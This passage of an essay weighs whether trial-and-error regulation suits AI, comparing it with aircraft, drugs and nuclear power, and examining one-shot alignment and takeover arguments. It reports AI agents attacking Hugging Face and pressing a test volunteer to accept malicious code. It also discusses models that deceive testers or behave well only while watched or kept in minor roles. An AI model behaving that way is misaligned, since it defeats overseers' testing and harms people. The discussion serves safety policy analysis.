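The 1 percent is only an illustration. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past ones, but there are no comparable past cases for an AI catastrophe. That is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, and also a reason not to rely on trial and error, which cannot safely reveal the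 true figure either.

### Whether there is one decisive attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will not get a second chance with superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces the book's explanation that developers must align an AI with their intentions "Before" it is capable of killing them, and that the alignment must still hold "After". Developers run all their tests before that point, but the result that matters comes after it.

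The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software, but they cannot go and repair it. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used pounds of force and another's expected newtons.

The comparison with a space probe explains why some mistakes can't be repaired, but NASA could build another probe. Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody able to try again. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* contrasts a mistake with a steam engine, which kills the driver at worst, with a mistake at the last step with superintelligent AI, which kills everyone.

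LeCun calls the idea that a slight error would kill everyone "ridiculous". He expects AI to improve gradually, passing through something like the intelligence of a cat, while developers correct its guardrails. He also says that many groups will build AI and that well-behaved systems can stop a rogue one.

The disagreement is largely about whether any AI system, or group of systems, could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over humanity (Carlsmith 2024, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*), which roughly means enough power to take control if it tried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks no new model will gain one, because new models need so much capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. He therefore thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it.

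His reasons make a sudden takeover by one model less likely, but they do not rule out a gradual one. People could hand more and more work to systems that share a fault, and discover it only when they could no longer manage without those systems or switch them off.

A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes a narrower reply from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who says Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that the decisive attempt must succeed with the claim that developers can learn nothing from earlier failures. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. NASA landed people on the Moon at the first attempt in July 1969, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed the descent to within about nine miles of the surface. AI researchers rehearse too, and Transformer describes how they deliberately create misaligned models, called "model organisms", to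 see which remedies work.

A rehearsal helps only as far as it resembles the real event. Apollo 10 rehearsed the Moon landing to within about nine miles of the surface, and the rest of the descent obeyed the same physics. But an AI system that could seize power would face a choice that no weaker system had faced, and developers could not safely offer it that choice in a test.

Small failures may still give warning before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did limited damage, and within days members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting AI systems down. Even the *Non-review*, which defends the idea of a decisive attempt, accepts that a system with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expected stronger rivals later, which would give people a warning. But the essay adds that a system almost certain to succeed would still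 be in a new situation. A warning also helps only if developers remove the cause of the failure rather than just train the next model to hide the signs.

A review in Lawfare judges the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. It says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks evidence for the claim in its title. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the argument, but the criticism is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that everyone will die, though LeCun has not shown that the danger is negligible either. Even a modest chance of an irreversible accident is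 enough reason not to rely on trial and error.

### How fast the designs change

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and by early December Gray Swan was publishing test results for Claude Fable 5.2. The FAA takes three to five years to certify a modified aircraft and five to nine years to certify an entirely new type. At a rate of about one new version every three months, 12 to 20 versions of Claude would come out during the first process and 20 to 36 during the second.

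Aircraft designs also stay in use far longer than AI models. The first Boeing 737 flew in 1967, and the 737 MAX is descended from it. When investigators find a fault in an airliner, the remedy may protect passengers for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced a model before anyone has finished investigating it.

Some lessons do carry over from one model to the next. Testers who learn to keep agents off the open internet can apply that to any model. Lessons about a model's own behaviour are less durable, especially if the underlying design changes. This weakens LeCun's comparison with turbojets, which kept the same basic principle through decades of refinement. He thinks that large language models, the basis of today's chatbots, cannot reach human-level intelligence and that a different kind of system will replace them. If he is right, developers will have to relearn many safety lessons.

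Legislators are slower still. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried, because they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and safety rules slow adoption in hospitals and banks. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks.

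*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. Amodei also says that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, which is evidence of fast adoption in at least one field. Narayanan and Kapoor concede an important exception in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). An attacker can use a new model at once, even if a hospital may need years to adopt it.

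Regulators do not have to move as fast as AI developers in everything. They can write a duty to secure a model's parameters or keep records once and apply it to every version. Some rules can also take effect automatically. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

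LeCun has also said that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, Gizmodo reports. But governments had been certifying airliners for decades before the Comet flew. Their rules did not stop de Havilland from building it or prevent the fatigue cracks, but they gave Britain the power to ground the aircraft as soon as the danger became clear.

### Finding the cause

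People need to know that a product caused harm before they can look for the fault in it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. A crash leaves a wreck and immediately damages the manufacturer's reputation. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do, because many other things also affect people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

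Robotaxis are like cars and aircraft in this respect. A chatbot that slowly worsens a user's delusions is more like social media, and the company that runs it may never learn that the chatbot contributed to the harm. A hacked company may not know that an AI agent did the hacking. Trial and error can fail in such cases even when each loss is small, because nobody counts the errors.

When an incident is clearly linked to an AI system, investigators can replay the situation but still cannot trace the behaviour to particular parts of the model. The Comet's investigators, by contrast, found a crack they could see and measure, and a stronger skin removed the problem in every aircraft fitted with one.

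### One model, many uses

Engineers could design the Comet's tank test because they knew how airlines would use the aircraft, but a general-purpose model has no typical use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which a model might write for a marketing team or for a thief who wants an employee's password. The two emails could be identical, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases without information about what the user will do with the email. No test of the model alone can therefore settle whether writing it is safe.

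They would therefore regulate mainly how people use AI, sector by sector. This restores some of the missing conditions, since a program that reads X-rays, for example, has one purpose, and a regulator can compare its answers with what doctors later find. LeCun made a similar point in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). After he said that a dangerous failure by a future AI system was about as likely as the next jetliner blowing up, his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, replied that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, while chatbots had no such requirements because the risk of major harm from them was small.

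That answer covers specialised products well, but it is weaker for general-purpose models, and the events of 2026 weakened it further. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not medical devices or cars, so no sector's regulator had approved them for anything. LeCun still thinks people exaggerate the danger. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and said that today's models are smart only in coding and mathematics. But coding skill is what makes a model useful for cyberattacks.

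### Machines that respond to the tester

Car and aircraft regulators have long dealt with people who act strategically. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing employees played down MCAS. Regulators can deter people and companies with fines, prison or the loss of a licence. They can also interview witnesses, some of whom will report their employers.

None of that works directly on an AI model. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its failures will not appear until it is in use.

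Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that developers can examine the inside of a system, use AI to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the model. They also argue that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job.

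Gradual promotion of this kind catches systems that are careless or take instructions too literally. It is much less useful against a system that behaves well only while its job is minor. Employers have the same problem with a patient, dishonest employee, but they can rely on most employees being different from one another, whereas every copy of a model may be dishonest in the same way.

LeCun says a desire to dominate would have to be built into AI, and he proposes a different kind of system that can only pursue a stated objective within fixed guardrails. He acknowledged in 2025 that designing those objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". He also agrees with critics that today's large language models, which companies are deploying, are not controllable. His confidence is therefore mainly in systems that nobody has built yet.

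### Accidents and misuse

An accident and an attack can cause the same damage but need different remedies. After terrorists flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, the US government took over passenger screening and ordered stronger cockpit doors. Nobody proposed recalling the Boeing 767, since the aircraft had worked as designed.

Correction is also harder when an opponent can respond. An attacker looks for a new weakness after one is fixed, whereas a fatigue crack does not move elsewhere when engineers strengthen an aircraft's skin. Security measures can create new dangers as well. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot used the reinforced door to lock the captain out of the cockpit, then deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

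Testing, reporting and correction apply fairly directly to AI accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. These defences also work against people who use open-weight models or no AI at all.

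How well defences work depends on whether a new AI ability helps attackers or defenders more. Software companies can use AI to find their own flaws and send out a fix. Nobody can fix the human body that way, and Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control the first two. Such controls would stop some attackers, but if a single success could kill a million people, it would be unwise to depend on them alone.

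### Medicines

Drug regulation fits AI better than aircraft certification does in one respect. Regulators often approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, relying instead on what happens to the people who take it. A company typically tries a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then thousands, and can stop if the results are bad. An AI developer could widen access to a model in similar stages.

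The modern drug approval system came from the thalidomide disaster. The sedative caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount, and in 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required rigorous trials. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking its American distributor for better evidence. Requiring approval before use thus protected most Americans from a harm that other countries discovered by accident.

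But a drug mainly harms the people who take it, and they can agree to join a trial. An AI agent can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the volunteer whom an agent pressed to accept malicious code during a British government test. Trials are also slow. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and he worries that AI will produce new drugs faster than those systems can handle.

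### Nuclear power and nuclear materials

Narayanan and Kapoor think that, among nuclear technologies, nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. Serious reactor accidents are too rare, and potentially too destructive, to rely on for safety lessons. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities set up an institute that inspects their plants and shares reports of minor failures. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies may have a similar reason to cooperate.

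Regulation was only one reason the American nuclear industry stalled, though critics blame it and say that rules would stifle AI in the same way. After Three Mile Island, regulators ordered changes to plants already under construction, which caused delays and raised costs. But American orders for new reactors had dried up several years earlier, when demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became more expensive. France also regulated its reactors, but it kept building them through the 1980s and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. It used a few standard designs, while American utilities built many different ones.

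Narayanan and Kapoor blame public backlash, which they say is generally thought to have "severely hobbled" nuclear power's potential. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima in 2011. If backlash was the main cause, rules that prevent a serious accident could protect an industry as well as the public. But too much caution can also cause deaths. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so more people died wherever coal was used instead of reactors.

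Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best models for regulating AI at present, but that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity and not only public safety. That would change what regulators do, because governments don't certify plutonium as safe for general sale. They restrict who may hold it, and international inspectors track it by weight, treating eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

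In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that such comparisons can be useful even where they fail, because they show which policies will not transfer. For example, accounting by weight can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but it would not work for an AI model, because a thief can copy the model's parameters and leave the original untouched. Many proposals would instead control advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train a leading model, although running a finished model takes far fewer.

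Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such controls can do more than delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities. Nuclear controls worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to make, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and warn that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. They would use the delay to strengthen defences, such as security for hospitals and power grids.

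Those defences are worth having whether or not Amodei's comparison comes true. If it does, a few months' delay could still matter, because governments could use the time to prepare. Amodei says the change may come "perhaps relatively soon" and that stricter measures should wait until it does. He gives severe biological risk as an example of what might require them, but does not say how a government would know when to act.
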